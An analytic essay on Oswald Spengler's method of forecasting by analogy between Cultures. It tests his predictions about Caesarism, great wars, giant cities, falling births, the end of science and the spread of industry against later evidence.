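# Oswald Spengler as a forecaster: his method, his predictions and how they fared

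## Spengler's method: dating the West's future by comparison with earlier cultures

Oswald Spengler (1880–1936) was a German schoolmaster turned private scholar who became famous for one book, *The Decline of the West*, published in two volumes in July 1918 and 1922. He argued that a small number of societies, among them Egypt, China and the Greco-Roman world, had lived through the same stages in the same order. He thought Europe and North America were most of the way through those stages, so a historian could work out what remained. By the time Charles Francis Atkinson's English translation appeared in 1926, the German printings had run to 90,000 copies, and a survey of the controversy had indexed some 400 critics.

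The dates of writing matter when judging the forecasts. The publisher's biographical note in the Knopf edition of Spengler's *The Decline of the West* traces the idea to the Agadir crisis of 1911, when a quarrel over Morocco brought France and Germany close to war. Spengler settled on the title in 1912 and had a complete manuscript when war broke out in 1914. He reworked it until the spring of 1917 and revised it again for an edition of 1922, which is the text Atkinson translated. The general idea is therefore older than the First World War, but Spengler revised the text we read during and after the war, and it mentions the war by name. David Engels, in *Key Thinkers of the Radical Right*, counts nearly seven years of writing. Afterwards Spengler lived in Munich with his sister, wrote political pamphlets beginning with *Prussianism and Socialism* (1919), and tried to get into conservative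 politics.

In the opening sentence of *The Decline of the West*, Spengler (1918) announced "the venture of predetermining history", by which he meant following the stages that the West had not yet lived through. He never listed the steps of his method, but they are easy enough to separate.

### From one line of history to several lives

Spengler begins by rejecting the division of history into ancient, medieval and modern. He objects that it treats a few recent centuries of West European life as the fixed point around which some six thousand years of other peoples' history revolve, with Egypt and Babylon as a prelude to Greece, and India and China relegated to footnotes. He called this the Ptolemaic system of history and offered his own as the Copernican one. He also objects that because "modern" is the last term of the series, people who use the scheme cannot ask what comes after it. Instead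 they prolong whichever trend they like best, such as reason, economic progress or world peace, which Spengler compared to expecting a growing caterpillar to keep growing for two or three years.

He replaced the single line of history with the separate lives of eight Cultures: Egyptian, Babylonian, Indian, Chinese, Classical (Greece and Rome together), Arabian, Mexican and Western. He treated each Culture as an organism rooted in its home region, with its own art, mathematics and even physics, and a life of about a thousand years before it hardened. He thought "mankind" as a whole had no plan or direction, any more than a family of butterflies has. He called the Western Culture Faustian, after the restless scholar of Goethe's play, because he thought a will towards the infinite drove it. He compared Cultures by their form and stage of growth, much as a botanist compares plants, and called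 this the morphology of history.

Next he divided each culture's life into phases. One of his tables uses the seasons, from a rural and religious spring to a winter of science, utility and big cities. The most important division for his forecasts is between Culture and Civilization, two words that Germans of his day used loosely and that he made into consecutive periods. Culture is the creative period, which later hardens into Civilization. A few giant cities then drain the countryside, a mass public forms, money becomes the measure of everything, and energy goes into expansion because nothing is left to develop inwardly. Spengler dated the change to the fourth century BC for the Classical world and the nineteenth century AD for the West. On this reading, the Romans were the late phase of Greek culture rather than the start of a new one.

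Spengler then matched phases across Cultures. He called two events or people "contemporary" if they hold the same place in their respective life cycles, however many centuries lie between them. By this measure Alexander and Napoleon are contemporary, since each stands on the threshold of Civilization, but Caesar and Napoleon, whom historians had paired for a hundred years, are not. Spengler insisted that outward likeness could mislead. Alexander and Caesar, he argued, look similar but have no inner connection, while Trajan and Rameses II look nothing alike but have the same significance.

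In the last step, Spengler reasoned that if each finished Culture had passed the point the West had reached and gone on to certain later phases, the West would go on to them too. He concluded that the Western future would last a few centuries and that one could calculate its essentials "from available precedents".

### Analogy in place of causes

These steps don't explain why one phase should follow another, an omission Spengler made on purpose. He wrote that mathematical law is the way to understand dead things and analogy is the way to understand living ones. He thought historians had borrowed the search for causes from physics without noticing. One school derives a society's art and religion from its economics, another derives the economics from the art and religion, and each proves its case. He believed that the course of a life has a different kind of necessity, the kind by which youth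 comes before age, and he called it destiny to distinguish it from causality.

Spengler therefore had to rely on the historian's own perception. He took his model from Goethe's studies of plants and animals, and listed his means as sympathy, observation, comparison, inward certainty and intellectual flair. These are talents more than procedures, which is awkward because he criticised earlier historians for drawing analogies without any technique and being right only by luck. His own analogies rest on something better than luck, since he pairs Napoleon with Alexander because of where each stands in the sequence of phases. But one must already have dated the phases to know where they stand, and he gives no rule for dating them that a second person could apply and check. Atkinson defended this looseness in his preface to Spengler by saying that nobody can draw a curve through a mass of plotted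 points while examining them one at a time. This defence is fair up to a point, but curve fitting usually includes a measure of how far the points lie from the line, which Spengler's method lacks.

### The table of political epochs

The first volume ends with three fold-out tables comparing cultures in thought, art and politics. The political table sets out the dated forecasts most plainly, and its exact wording matters because loose paraphrases circulate on the web. One such paraphrase gives the West a "pre-death emergency" around 2000, a phrase that appears nowhere in Atkinson's translation of the table. The section on Civilization follows, with its entries shortened.

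| Phase | Egyptian | Classical | Chinese | Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination of money ("democracy") | 1680 (1788)–1580 BC: Hyksos period, foreign generals as dictators | 300–100 BC: from Alexander's aftermath to the demagogues and Marius | 480–230 BC: the Contending States | 1800–2000: from Napoleon to the World War; great powers, constitutions, wars of annihilation |
| Formation of Caesarism; force defeats money | 1580–1350 BC: 18th Dynasty, Thutmose III | 100 BC–AD 100: Sulla to Domitian | 250 BC–AD 26: the First Emperor, Western Han | 2000–2200 |
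| Maturing of the final form | 1350–1205 BC: 19th Dynasty, Rameses II | AD 100–300: Trajan to Aurelian | AD 25–220: Eastern Han | after 2200 |

Spengler used "the rule of money" to mean that economic power takes control of political institutions without abolishing them. Parliaments and parties continue, but a few people whose names the public may not know make the decisions elsewhere. He noted that the outward form of the Roman state changed little between the elder Scipio and Augustus, although everything behind it had changed. In the next stage, Caesarism, individuals who command force push the money powers aside and rule personally behind constitutional forms that have lost their meaning. Nations meanwhile dissolve into a shapeless population under an increasingly crude despotism. In the last phase, the rulers' families treat the world as loot. The imperial machinery grows rigid and weak,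 younger peoples or foreign conquerors encroach on it, and primitive ways of living re-emerge within a highly civilized society.

The two lower cells of the Western column contain only dates, which Spengler clearly got by shifting the Classical ones. The Classical money phase begins in 300 BC and the Western one in 1800, about 2,100 years later. Adding the same interval to 100 BC and AD 100 gives 2000 and 2200. The interval also roughly fits the details. Gaius Flaminius, the Roman politician who pressed for the conquest of northern Italy and whom the table dates to 220 BC, corresponds to around 1880, when Cecil Rhodes was making a fortune in South Africa. Spengler names Flaminius and Rhodes as counterparts, each a forerunner of Caesars. The World War corresponds to the 180s BC, close to the passage from the Hellenistic to the Roman age, where Spengler placed it. A Western Julius Caesar would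 appear around 2050 by the same calculation, but Spengler printed no such date and said only that the day of the Western Caesars was still distant.

The table's other columns give different dates. By Spengler's dating, the rule of money lasted 250 years in China, which would extend the Western one to 2050. In Egypt it lasted one century, which would have ended the Western one in 1900, or about two centuries if one counts from the bracketed date of 1788 BC, which gives 2008. The same calculation for the end of Caesarism gives 2130 or 2238 from the Egyptian column and roughly 2300 from the Chinese. The dates therefore vary by about 150 years for the first boundary and about 170 for the second. Spengler reported neither range, and instead took the Classical lengths and rounded them. In the second volume of *The Decline of the West*, Spengler (1922) was a little looser, writing that the passage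 from Napoleonism to Caesarism takes "at least two centuries" and occurs in every Culture. That makes 2000 the earliest date for the West to complete the passage. The two-century minimum fits Egypt only if one counts from 1788 BC.

The Chinese column supplied content, though not dates. During the era of the Contending States, some thinkers wanted an alliance of states to hold off the expanding power of Tsin (now usually written Qin), but Tsin conquered them all. In a text he revised when the League of Nations was already meeting in Geneva, Spengler called that earlier alliance a League of Nations and its resistance futile. In this most concrete form of his method, he finds the matching moment in an earlier culture, sees which side won, and expects its counterpart to win in the West.

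### What "decline" meant

The title *The Decline of the West* has misled many people. The German word *Untergang* can describe a sunset or a shipwreck, and Spengler meant a slow decline, like a sunset. He said the book used the fate of the Classical world to describe a phase of several centuries that the West was just entering. His dates for the Classical decline include Rome at its greatest extent, under Trajan. He thought such late empires could last hundreds or even thousands of years after their creative life had ended.

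Spengler thought that the West's great painting, great music and new architecture were over, and that empire, organization and engineering lay ahead. He saw Cecil Rhodes, with his Cape-to-Cairo railway and private armies, as the first man of a new age, which he called Western, "Teutonic" and above all German. He therefore hoped the young would take up "technics instead of lyrics", the sea instead of the paintbrush, and politics instead of the theory of knowledge. By technics he meant, as he later explained, any procedure a living being uses to get its way in the world, with machines as one late form.

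Spengler was annoyed when reviewers called this pessimism, and some later scholars agree with him. Lewis, in *Oswald Spengler and the Politics of Decline*, argues that the usual picture of the book as gloomy and fatalistic is misleading, since Spengler devoted so much of it to the kind of leadership that would make Germany the foremost power of the declining West. Lewis seems right about the gloom, but the fatalism is harder to deny. Spengler leaves his readers free only to do what is necessary or to do nothing, and he says outright that the outcome does not depend on the will of individuals, classes or peoples.

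### What kind of forecast this is

Spengler gives an order of events and windows of about two centuries each, whereas a modern forecaster would say what will happen, by when, and with what probability. He attaches no probabilities because he believes the next phases will come with "the unalterable necessity of destiny". He also limits his claim to what is typical of a phase and treats the rest as incidental. This leaves names, places and particular wars open, and an event that fits badly can always be classed as incidental.

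Spengler also did not say what would prove him wrong, though he declared in the preface of December 1917 that events had "justified much and refuted nothing". Five years later, in the preface to the revised edition, he called his discovery true for himself and for the leading minds of the coming time, but not true in itself. This seems to conflict with his claim to know what must happen to everyone.

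Spengler did not say what would prove his table wrong, but readers can partly work it out. The table would fail if the phases came in the wrong order, or if the West reached 2200 with elected governments that still held real power. No one can test the second condition until then, and his table starts Caesarism only at about 2000, so present evidence on it is partial at best. The book makes few claims with dates narrow enough for readers to check now. One is that the conflicts in Ibsen's plays about middle-class marriage rested on premises that did not exist until about 1850 and could scarcely last beyond 1950.

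## The political and social forecasts of 1918–1922, and what happened

Most of the period Spengler gave for Caesarism is still ahead, but the second volume of *The Decline of the West* also contains predictions with earlier dates that readers can already check. Spengler wrote that parliaments would become "a solemn and empty pageantry" in the twentieth century, as the English monarchy had in the nineteenth. He expected the strict forms of the Western state to reach their lowest point "in the next hundred years", or by about 2022. He also expected professional armies to impose their will on comfortable civilians within two generations, or roughly by the 1980s.

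### How money was to give way to force

Spengler thought democracy would destroy itself. A constitution gives people votes, but organising voters costs money, and whoever pays picks the candidates. The party organisation then recruits its own successors. He concluded that the wider the franchise, the less power the electorate has. He thought newspaper owners, and he had Britain's Lord Northcliffe in mind, weakened voters further by shaping their opinions. Most people, in his view, read one paper, believed what it repeated and failed to notice when it changed hands. An owner could suppress an opinion without a censor by not printing it.

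Next, people stop believing in political programmes. Spengler thought such theories lasted about two centuries, until people grew bored with them, without anyone having refuted them. A party that has lost its beliefs becomes the personal following of a man who can pay for it. Spengler's model was Julius Caesar, who borrowed so much as a young politician that Crassus had to guarantee twenty million sesterces before the creditors would let him leave for his province. Caesar then grew immensely rich by conquering Gaul, and he also had an army. Once a commander has both, he no longer needs lenders, and Caesarism can begin.

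Many people in 1922 believed that money ran parliaments, and Marxists had said so for decades. Spengler added that force would then break money's power. "Money is overthrown and abolished only by blood", he wrote. By "blood" and "race" he meant inherited vigour and fitness to command, which he thought only some families and peoples had. The rise of strongmen is therefore not enough to confirm his forecast. A ruler who governs in partnership with the rich counts against it, and so does a parliament that can still remove a government.

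Spengler did badly on the nearer dates. Legislatures were still more than pageantry: Congress drove Richard Nixon from office in 1974, the House of Commons brought down a British government in 1979, and the Bundestag replaced one West German chancellor with another in 1982. The West had also not become a struggle between private powers by 2022, although a crowd had attacked the US Capitol in 2021 to stop a transfer of office.

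Spengler's forecast about armies fared better, at least in part. He expected volunteer professionals to replace conscripts, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers to replace millions. The Second World War was fought with even larger conscript armies, but the United States ended its draft in 1973 and most of Western Europe followed after the Cold War. Those professional armies did not take power. The nearest case is the Algiers putsch of April 1961, when French generals rebelled with the support of professional regiments. Conscripts refused to follow them, and the revolt collapsed within days.

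### Caesars before and after 2000

Mussolini took power in 1922, the year the second volume appeared, and Hitler followed in 1933. Many readers took them for the Caesars Spengler had predicted, but by his table they came two generations too early. P2P Foundation's *Oswald Spengler on Caesarism* reproduces an essay by P. J. Collins, who notes that Spengler refused to equate Caesarism with National Socialism. Collins finds the confusion understandable because the nationalist governments of the time believed they were breaking the power of money. Spengler did see Mussolini as a sign of what was coming. A defender can therefore call the interwar dictators forerunners, but this does little to confirm a dated forecast, because Spengler gave no date for forerunners.

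Democracy returned to West Germany and Italy after 1945, reached Portugal, Greece and Spain in the years after 1974, and then spread through Latin America and Eastern Europe. In 2000, when Spengler expected Caesarism to begin, the West had far more working parliaments than in 1922. This growth is consistent with his table, which has the period of money and democracy last until that year, but it contradicts his statement that parliaments would be empty shows by then.

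The trend has since reversed, at about the time Spengler predicted. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which scores countries on their elections, courts and freedom of expression, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. Its *Democracy Report 2025* called this the first autocratic majority in more than twenty years. Forty-five countries were becoming more autocratic and nineteen more democratic. Fifty-six of the autocracies were electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair. These regimes are close to what Spengler meant by personal rule behind dead forms, and they are the best evidence in his favour.

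But most of those countries lie outside the West. V-Dem found that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracy, and India makes up a large part of that figure. In Spengler's scheme, India went through its own Caesarism more than two thousand years ago, so its politics today are not evidence for or against his forecast for the West. Within the West, the evidence for the forecast comes from a few countries, chiefly Hungary, which V-Dem classed as an electoral autocracy, and the United States under Donald Trump.

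In the United States, wealth and personal power have worked together. Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump, and then took a post in the new administration. Spengler foresaw rich men buying the means of persuasion, but he thought readers wouldn't notice the sale, and this one was widely noticed. Russia better fits his last step, in which force displaces money. Vladimir Putin's government jailed the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003 and made the other magnates depend on the Kremlin. However, Spengler did not count Russia as part of the West. In the countries he was writing about, force has so far joined money far more than it has displaced it.

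### The case that he was right

Several writers have nevertheless thought there was some truth in Spengler's forecasts. David Engels, a historian of Rome, argued in *Le Déclin* (2013) that the European Union was repeating the crisis of the late Roman Republic and would probably end in authoritarian rule. That year Robert Merry applied Spengler's thesis to the decline of American leadership. Rojek (2018), in *The longue durée of Spengler's thesis of the decline of the West*, wrote of a "New Caesarism" that grows because parliamentary democracy keeps promising more than it delivers. He asked what Spengler could teach us about Trump, Putin, Theresa May, Marine Le Pen, Geert Wilders and Nikolaos Michaloliakos, leader of the Greek neo-fascist party Golden Dawn.

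Eight years later, that list is a useful test, though Rojek did not offer it as a forecast. May resigned in 2019 after Parliament repeatedly rejected her plan for leaving the European Union. A Greek court convicted Michaloliakos in 2020 of running a criminal organisation. Le Pen lost the presidential elections of 2017 and 2022. Wilders's party came first in the Dutch election of 2023, but he never became prime minister. Trump lost in 2020, left office and won again in 2024. Only Putin has ruled without interruption. Courts, parliaments and voters still mattered a good deal in the Western cases.

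Theodor Adorno's respect for Spengler is notable because the German Marxist philosopher disliked nearly everything about the book. As Rojek recounts, Adorno called its account of history astrological and objected to its "tyranny of categories" and its factual errors. Yet he kept returning to it, and grudgingly respected what Spengler had noticed about segregated cities, unequal wealth and the crisis of parliaments. One can accept these observations and still think that Spengler's comparison with Rome contributed nothing to them.

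Spengler's forecast of strongmen was also very hard to get wrong, because most people have lived under personal rulers for most of recorded history, and he allowed two hundred years and named no country. The idea wasn't new either. Auguste Romieu, a French official, announced an age of Caesars in 1850, a year before Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in Paris. Spengler would deserve real credit if old and wealthy democracies kept their elections but lost the ability to remove their rulers, and if those rulers then subdued the rich. The first condition is a concern in 2026, but rulers have hardly begun to subdue the rich.

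People turn to Spengler when things go badly, which makes his record seem better than it is. The National Interest's *The Great Doomsayer* describes how critics had dismissed him by the middle of the century, when Western democracy was recovering. Rojek finds that interest in him revived when America entered the Second World War, during the Cold War and again during the troubles of the European Union.

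An extract that many teachers use ends with the masses obeying the Caesars and the world being "better for it". Neither those lines nor any such reassurance appears in Atkinson's translation of the section on Caesarism, which ends with peasants enduring while soldier-emperors fight over them, and with the remark that we may marvel at this or lament it.

### The age of great wars and the German empire

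Spengler dated the West's period of Contending States from Napoleon. He thought its first century had been fairly peaceful, until the World War, because the powers were so heavily armed that none dared start a war. He expected the next century to be "one of actually Contending States", in which small professional armies would fight for control of the whole world and draw in India, China, South Africa, Russia and Islam. The struggle would end, as in Rome and China, with one power dominant. A long peace among the great powers would count against this forecast, as would a Western order established without conquest.

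Spengler correctly predicted another war. He wrote that the Washington naval conference of 1921 would be the prelude to further wars, as the Hague peace conference of 1907 had been to the last one. Twenty years later Japan and the United States, which had both signed the Washington treaties, were fighting in the Pacific. But great powers had fought one another in the 1850s, 1866, 1870, 1904 and 1914, so anyone could reasonably have predicted another war within a generation.

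Spengler's predicted sequence failed after 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades but never fought directly. *The Long View*, a sympathetic essay, credits him with foreseeing both the Cold War and how it ended. That seems generous, given the text of 1922. He describes a "war without war" very well, and it reminds a reader today of nuclear deterrence, but he was describing the nineteenth century and believed that kind of standoff was over.

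Spengler's forecast of a final empire has fared worse. He wrote that Germany, as "the last nation of the West", was destined to complete its Civilization. Dreher, in the American quarterly VQR in 1939, traced the same hopes through the pamphlets, where Spengler set a Prussian ethic of duty and work against an English ethic of getting rich. Germany's attempt at empire failed in 1945, and today Germany is the largest economy in the European Union, which its members joined by treaty. The United States has led the West since 1945 and has bases around the world, so a defender can put it in Germany's place. But Spengler had called America "rather a region than a State", and he expected its division of power between President and Congress to give way in real danger to the sort of strongman rule he associated with Mexico. He later expected that the country would not survive the Depression, which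 *The Long View* counts as a plain miss.

By 1933 Spengler was less confident about Germany. *The Hour of Decision*, published that year, warned that a second world war might be close and that Germany, in the middle of Europe, was in danger. He thought class revolt threatened the West from below, while the peoples he called "coloured" threatened it from outside. According to a letter to The New York Review of Books, the body of the book grew from a 1929 lecture and was finished before the Nazis took power, while the introduction dates from July 1933. The letter uses these dates to dispute the claim that Spengler had been an unrelenting opponent of the regime. Spengler had voted for Hitler in 1932, but he found him vulgar when they met, Nazi reviewers attacked the book, and the party eventually banned it.

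Spengler's most famous successful forecast dates from the last months of his life. In the spring of 1936 he reportedly wrote to Hans Frank, a leading Nazi lawyer, that in ten years a German Reich would probably no longer exist. The Reich fell nine years later. Popular accounts repeat the line without saying where the letter is or who first published it, so it is safer to treat the remark as attributed to him. If he did write it, it is his most precise forecast, since it names a state and a deadline. It also contradicts his theory, which required Germany to lead the West for centuries, so he could have reached it only by setting his table aside and judging the Nazi government directly.

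### Cities of ten to twenty million

Spengler's forecast about cities can be tested against population figures. He foresaw, long after the year 2000, "cities laid out for ten to twenty million inhabitants", spread across the countryside, with buildings that would dwarf those of his own day and traffic that his readers would think mad. Gioia notes in *The Future of Big Cities* that the largest cities of Europe and the United States had only around five million people in 1920.

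Spengler was right about the size of future cities, but his date was much too late. By the United Nations' older series, the New York urban area had more than twelve million people in 1950, half a century before the earliest date he could have meant. The UN's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* counts 33 cities of ten million or more, and the largest, Jakarta with about 42 million people and Dhaka with 37 million, are well above his upper limit. He was also right about the sprawl, though he had already seen the pattern in London's suburbs. London had grown from about one million people to more than six million during the nineteenth century, and extending that trend would have given an earlier date than his.

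He also tied the giant city to the old age of a Civilization, which doesn't fit where these cities are now. Nineteen of the 33 are in Asia, and Davis, in *Planet of Slums*, describes Lagos growing from 300,000 people in 1950 to ten million in the early 2000s. Spengler had a possible answer, since he thought the forms of a late Civilization could spread anywhere, as Greek and Roman building had spread to Palmyra. But he also thought the people of the world-city stop having children, and Nigerian women still have more than four each on average.

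### Centuries of depopulation

Spengler also forecast a fall in births. He wrote that every Civilization enters a stage of "appalling depopulation" that lasts for centuries. He argued that the turning point comes when educated people begin to treat having children as "a question of pro's and con's", which peasants never do. He did not think poverty was the cause. He put much of the blame on independent women, taking his examples from Ibsen's plays, and complained that the decline was worst where American "stock" was oldest. He also held that governments could do nothing about it, citing Italy, which had emptied even though Augustus passed marriage laws and Trajan fed poor children.

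Birth rates in Europe and North America have fallen well below the roughly two children per woman that keep a population stable. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts Europe's rate at about 1.4. Government spending has not reversed the decline where governments have tried hardest. South Korea, for example, has spent heavily for twenty years while its rate fell to around 0.7. Spengler was right about the direction of births, and his remark about pros and cons describes modern family planning fairly well.

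But the fall in births was already under way when he wrote. French births had been declining for a century, and he himself cites Theodore Roosevelt's complaints about "race suicide". The later decline wasn't steady either, since American women were having more than three and a half children each in the late 1950s. The West has not emptied. The population of the United States has roughly tripled since 1922, partly through immigration, and Europe has far more people than it had then, though its total has stopped growing. The Roman precedent is also weaker than he believed, because widely used modern estimates have the empire's population still rising until the plague of the 160s. One century is too short to settle a forecast that spans several, but the depopulation he described has barely started.

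China's low birth rate does not fit Spengler's chronology, although East Asia at first looks like strong support for him. China and Japan are old societies with birth rates among the lowest in the world, and the UN's central projection has China's population falling from 1.4 billion to less than half that by 2100. But in Spengler's chronology, Chinese Civilization reached its final form around AD 220. He thought such populations afterwards became peasants without history, who refilled the land with "primitive fertility" after every disaster. By his scheme China should have a high birth rate now, as it did for most of the twentieth century.

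Spengler's theory can accommodate East Asia's low birth rates if the region has taken over Western Civilization and its sterility with it. He allowed for such borrowing when he described Japan as a country that had received a finished Civilization from China and could reflect it like moonlight. But if schooling, contraception, city housing and paid work for women can bring down births in Seoul within two generations, they can do the same in Milan, and no thousand-year life cycle is needed to explain the decline in either city. Demographers would also expect births to fall in countries as different as Iran, Thailand and Chile, as they have, though Spengler's chronology does not place those countries at the same stage of the cycle.

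## The forecasts that science and machine technology would end, and what happened

In 1918 Spengler also wrote that the time of the great mathematicians was past and that physics was nearing the limits of its possibilities. He thought that by 1900 nobody of the calibre of Gauss or Helmholtz was left, only "brilliant gleaners" who sorted and finished what others had found. He predicted that a new religious inwardness would overcome science "in this very century". He expected whatever sciences survived in the West to merge into a single study of human character within a hundred years, by about 2018.

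He based this forecast on the Greeks. In his scheme Western mathematics began with Descartes, as Greek mathematics had begun with Pythagoras. Each matured after a century, flourished for three, and ended as its Culture passed into Civilization. The great century of Greek science was the third BC. Collectors such as Pliny came later, followed by Ptolemy and Galen, whom he dismissed as copyists. Ptolemy's work weakens this precedent, because his planetary models were largely his own and astronomers used them for some fourteen centuries. Diophantus, the most inventive algebraist of the Roman period, would also count against the pattern if Spengler hadn't assigned him to a different Culture, the Arabian.

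Swer (2019), in *The Decline of Western Science*, defends Spengler against the philosopher Susan Haack, who read him as forecasting the end of all science and repeating a belief of the 1890s that scientists had already made the major discoveries. Swer replies that Spengler knew the new physics, including Niels Bohr's model of the atom, and expected only pure science to end soon. Applied science would continue for as long as the West did. On this reading, the cause lay outside science, in a public that had grown tired of truths about nature and wanted useful results. Gifted people would then take up other work. Swer suggests that the "gleaners" partly described Spengler's own time, when German industry was replacing independent scholars with salaried specialists.

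The forecast plainly failed, and Swer doesn't claim otherwise. Heisenberg and Schrödinger created quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, and Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The public also kept paying for knowledge without an obvious use. European governments built a 27-kilometre particle accelerator near Geneva, where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012.

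Spengler did better on two smaller points. He expected the separate sciences to converge, and physicists later explained the chemical bond, while chemists and physicists together transformed biology. He was also right that large groups of specialists would do more of the scientific work. But both trends were already visible when he wrote, and neither ended science.

### The defence that he was early

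Some scientists think Spengler was right that science would decline and wrong only about when. In *The Twilight of the Scientific Age*, López Corredoira (2013) concedes that physicists were making important discoveries while Spengler was announcing the end of physics. But he calls Spengler "ahead of his time" and thinks the decline may last decades or centuries, as Rome's did after Marcus Aurelius.

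López Corredoira, an astrophysicist, bases his argument mainly on the rising cost of science. About 115,000 people published a scientific paper in the nineteenth century, most of them only one. By 2006 some 5.8 million scientists and engineers worked in research and development, and a single large telescope could cost a billion euros. He thinks this effort produces less and less. Rich countries already spent about 3 per cent of their income on research and development, which he suspected was close to the most a society could afford. South Korea now spends about 5 per cent, so that ceiling was too low. His point about diminishing returns is more serious, but discoveries can become more expensive without becoming fewer or less important. He also says science has lost its "spirit", but adds that nobody can measure that spirit, so it is hard to know what evidence would change his mind.

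The Russian mathematician Igor Shafarevich (1923–2017) also thought Spengler's forecast covered a longer period. Remizov (2025), in *Remembering Igor R. Shafarevich*, reports this view sympathetically but accepts that science rose in the twentieth century. In a forecast of his own, Shafarevich calculated in 1974 that spending on science would exceed society's entire product by 2000 if it kept growing at the same rate, and he expected insuperable difficulties in the 1980s. Spending grew more slowly, and science continued. In an article printed around 1980, he warned that the volume of publications would destroy mathematics within a generation unless it found a higher purpose. Mathematicians have complained about the number of papers ever since, but mathematical research has continued.

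If science does decline in this century, Spengler will deserve little credit for predicting it. He took his date from the comparison with Greece, so moving it by a century or more abandons the part of the forecast that came from his method.

### *Man and Technics*

In 1918 Spengler expected engineering to flourish while pure science faded. By 1931 he thought engineering would end too. That year the Deutsches Museum in Munich, a museum of technology, invited him to join its managing committee, and he gave a lecture at its annual meeting. According to *Spengler's "Der Mensch und die Technik"* (Farrenkopf, 1991), the guests apparently expected a talk on modern technology but heard a sketch of human history from its beginnings. Spengler published a longer version of the lecture in July.

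The last chapter of *Man and Technics* (Spengler, 1931) gives three causes for a collapse that he thought had already begun: talented people were leaving engineering, workers were rebelling against machine work, and the West had taught its techniques to the rest of the world.

Spengler roughly estimated that industry needed a hundred thousand outstanding minds as organisers, inventors and engineers. For fifty years, he wrote, engineering had attracted the ablest "white youth". Now they were turning to sport, occultism and Indian philosophy, or escaping to remoter parts of the earth, much as he thought people had done in the Rome of Augustus. Soon, he predicted, only second-rate talent would remain. He thought even a constant level of ability would be dangerous, because nineteenth-century technology had depended on a rising one.

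The number of researchers and engineers has grown instead. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, and the United States alone employs more than a million and a half engineers. These counts don't measure how many of them are outstanding, which was Spengler's real concern. But the people who invented the transistor, the jet airliner and the microprocessor after 1931 were hardly inferior to their predecessors. A defender could point out that foreign students on temporary visas now earn more than half of American doctorates in engineering, which may mean that fewer of the young people Spengler had in mind want the work. But it also means that people from India and China want it very much, although his theory implies that they should feel no inner attraction to it.

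### The revolt of the hands

Spengler's second cause was a mutiny of the "hands" against the "heads". He thought early builders had understood what they were building together, whereas factory workers made parts whose purpose they didn't know and hated their leaders because they couldn't see the leaders' harder work. He saw the mutiny in sabotage, strikes and suicide, and thought it could make organised work impossible everywhere. If it did, he thought, the leaders might escape, but the masses that industry had created would be lost.

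Spengler thought workers were rebelling against the machine itself, whoever owned it, so no settlement with the owners could end the revolt. He was writing five years after the British General Strike of 1926, a year in which Britain lost about 162 million working days to labour disputes. In 2022, its worst year for strikes in more than three decades, Britain lost about 2.5 million. The United States had 470 strikes and lockouts involving a thousand or more workers in 1952 and 31 in 2024, according to government figures. Workers had gained higher pay, votes and unions that could bargain for them, and later many unions lost members and power. Spengler left little room for either development.

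He also denied that machines save labour, arguing that each invention creates new wants and that the number of hands needed grows with the number of machines. This is one of his better observations, though he overstated it. The United States employs more than three times as many people as it did in 1929, despite nearly a century of mechanisation. But about a fifth of American workers were on farms in 1930, and only a tiny share of Americans now grow the country's food. The average German works around 1,350 hours a year, down from more than 2,000. Machines have saved a great deal of labour on each task, and people have used some of the saving for leisure and the rest to make and do other things.

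### The export of technical knowledge

Spengler thought the third cause, which he called "treason to technics", was the most serious. Western power had rested on a monopoly of industry. Other countries had coal, but only Western engineers knew how to use it. At the end of the nineteenth century, Western countries began to export their methods, engineers and managers along with their goods, and taught technical subjects to anyone who came to their universities. Japan took thirty years to learn, and in its war with Russia in 1904–05 it showed technical skill that its teachers could learn from. Spengler expected low-wage industry in East Asia, India, South America and South Africa to ruin whole industrial districts of the West. He thought Western workers would suffer most, because their high wages depended on the monopoly.

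He described all this as a struggle between "white" and "coloured" peoples. These categories were as much political as physical, since in a footnote he counted Russians and some southern Europeans as "coloured".

His forecast that industry would spread is the clearest success in the book. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that in 1928 the United States, Germany, Britain and France made about two-thirds of the world's manufactures, while China, Japan and India together made less than a tenth. The table below combines World Bank manufacturing figures with robot installations from the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025* and patent applications from the World Intellectual Property Organization's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2024*.

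| Country | Share of world manufacturing, 2023 | Industrial robots installed, 2024 | Patent applications by its residents and firms, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 28% | 295,000 | 1.64 million |
| United States | about 17% | 34,000 | 518,000 |
| Japan | about 5% | 44,500 | 414,000 |
| Germany | about 5% | 27,000 | 133,000 |
| South Korea | about 3% | 31,000 | 288,000 |

The patent column overstates China's position, because local governments there long paid firms to file patents, but the other two columns leave little doubt that production has moved to China. Spengler was also right that low-wage competition would damage old industrial towns. American manufacturing employment fell from about 19.5 million in 1979 to under 13 million, though automation accounts for part of the fall.

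Spengler was wrong about the speed and the consequences. He took the unemployment of 1931 for the start of the catastrophe and blamed it on foreign competition, but it came mainly from a collapse of credit and spending. Within twenty-five years Western Europe was short of workers. Real wages in the West are now several times higher than in 1931, although the monopoly he thought supported them has gone.

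It is also doubtful that anyone committed the "treason". Britain had tried secrecy long before. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and banned the export of much machinery until 1843, but Belgium, France and the United States industrialised anyway.

### Would others throw the machine away?

Moving factories from Manchester to Shanghai would relocate machine technology, not end it, so Spengler needed a further premise to predict its end. He thought that only Faustian people had an inner need for machines, because they wanted victory over nature for its own sake. For everyone else, he thought, technology was "only a weapon" against the West, to be dropped after the fight like a branch picked up in the woods. Once the West had fallen, he expected railways and steamships to be as dead as the old Roman roads.

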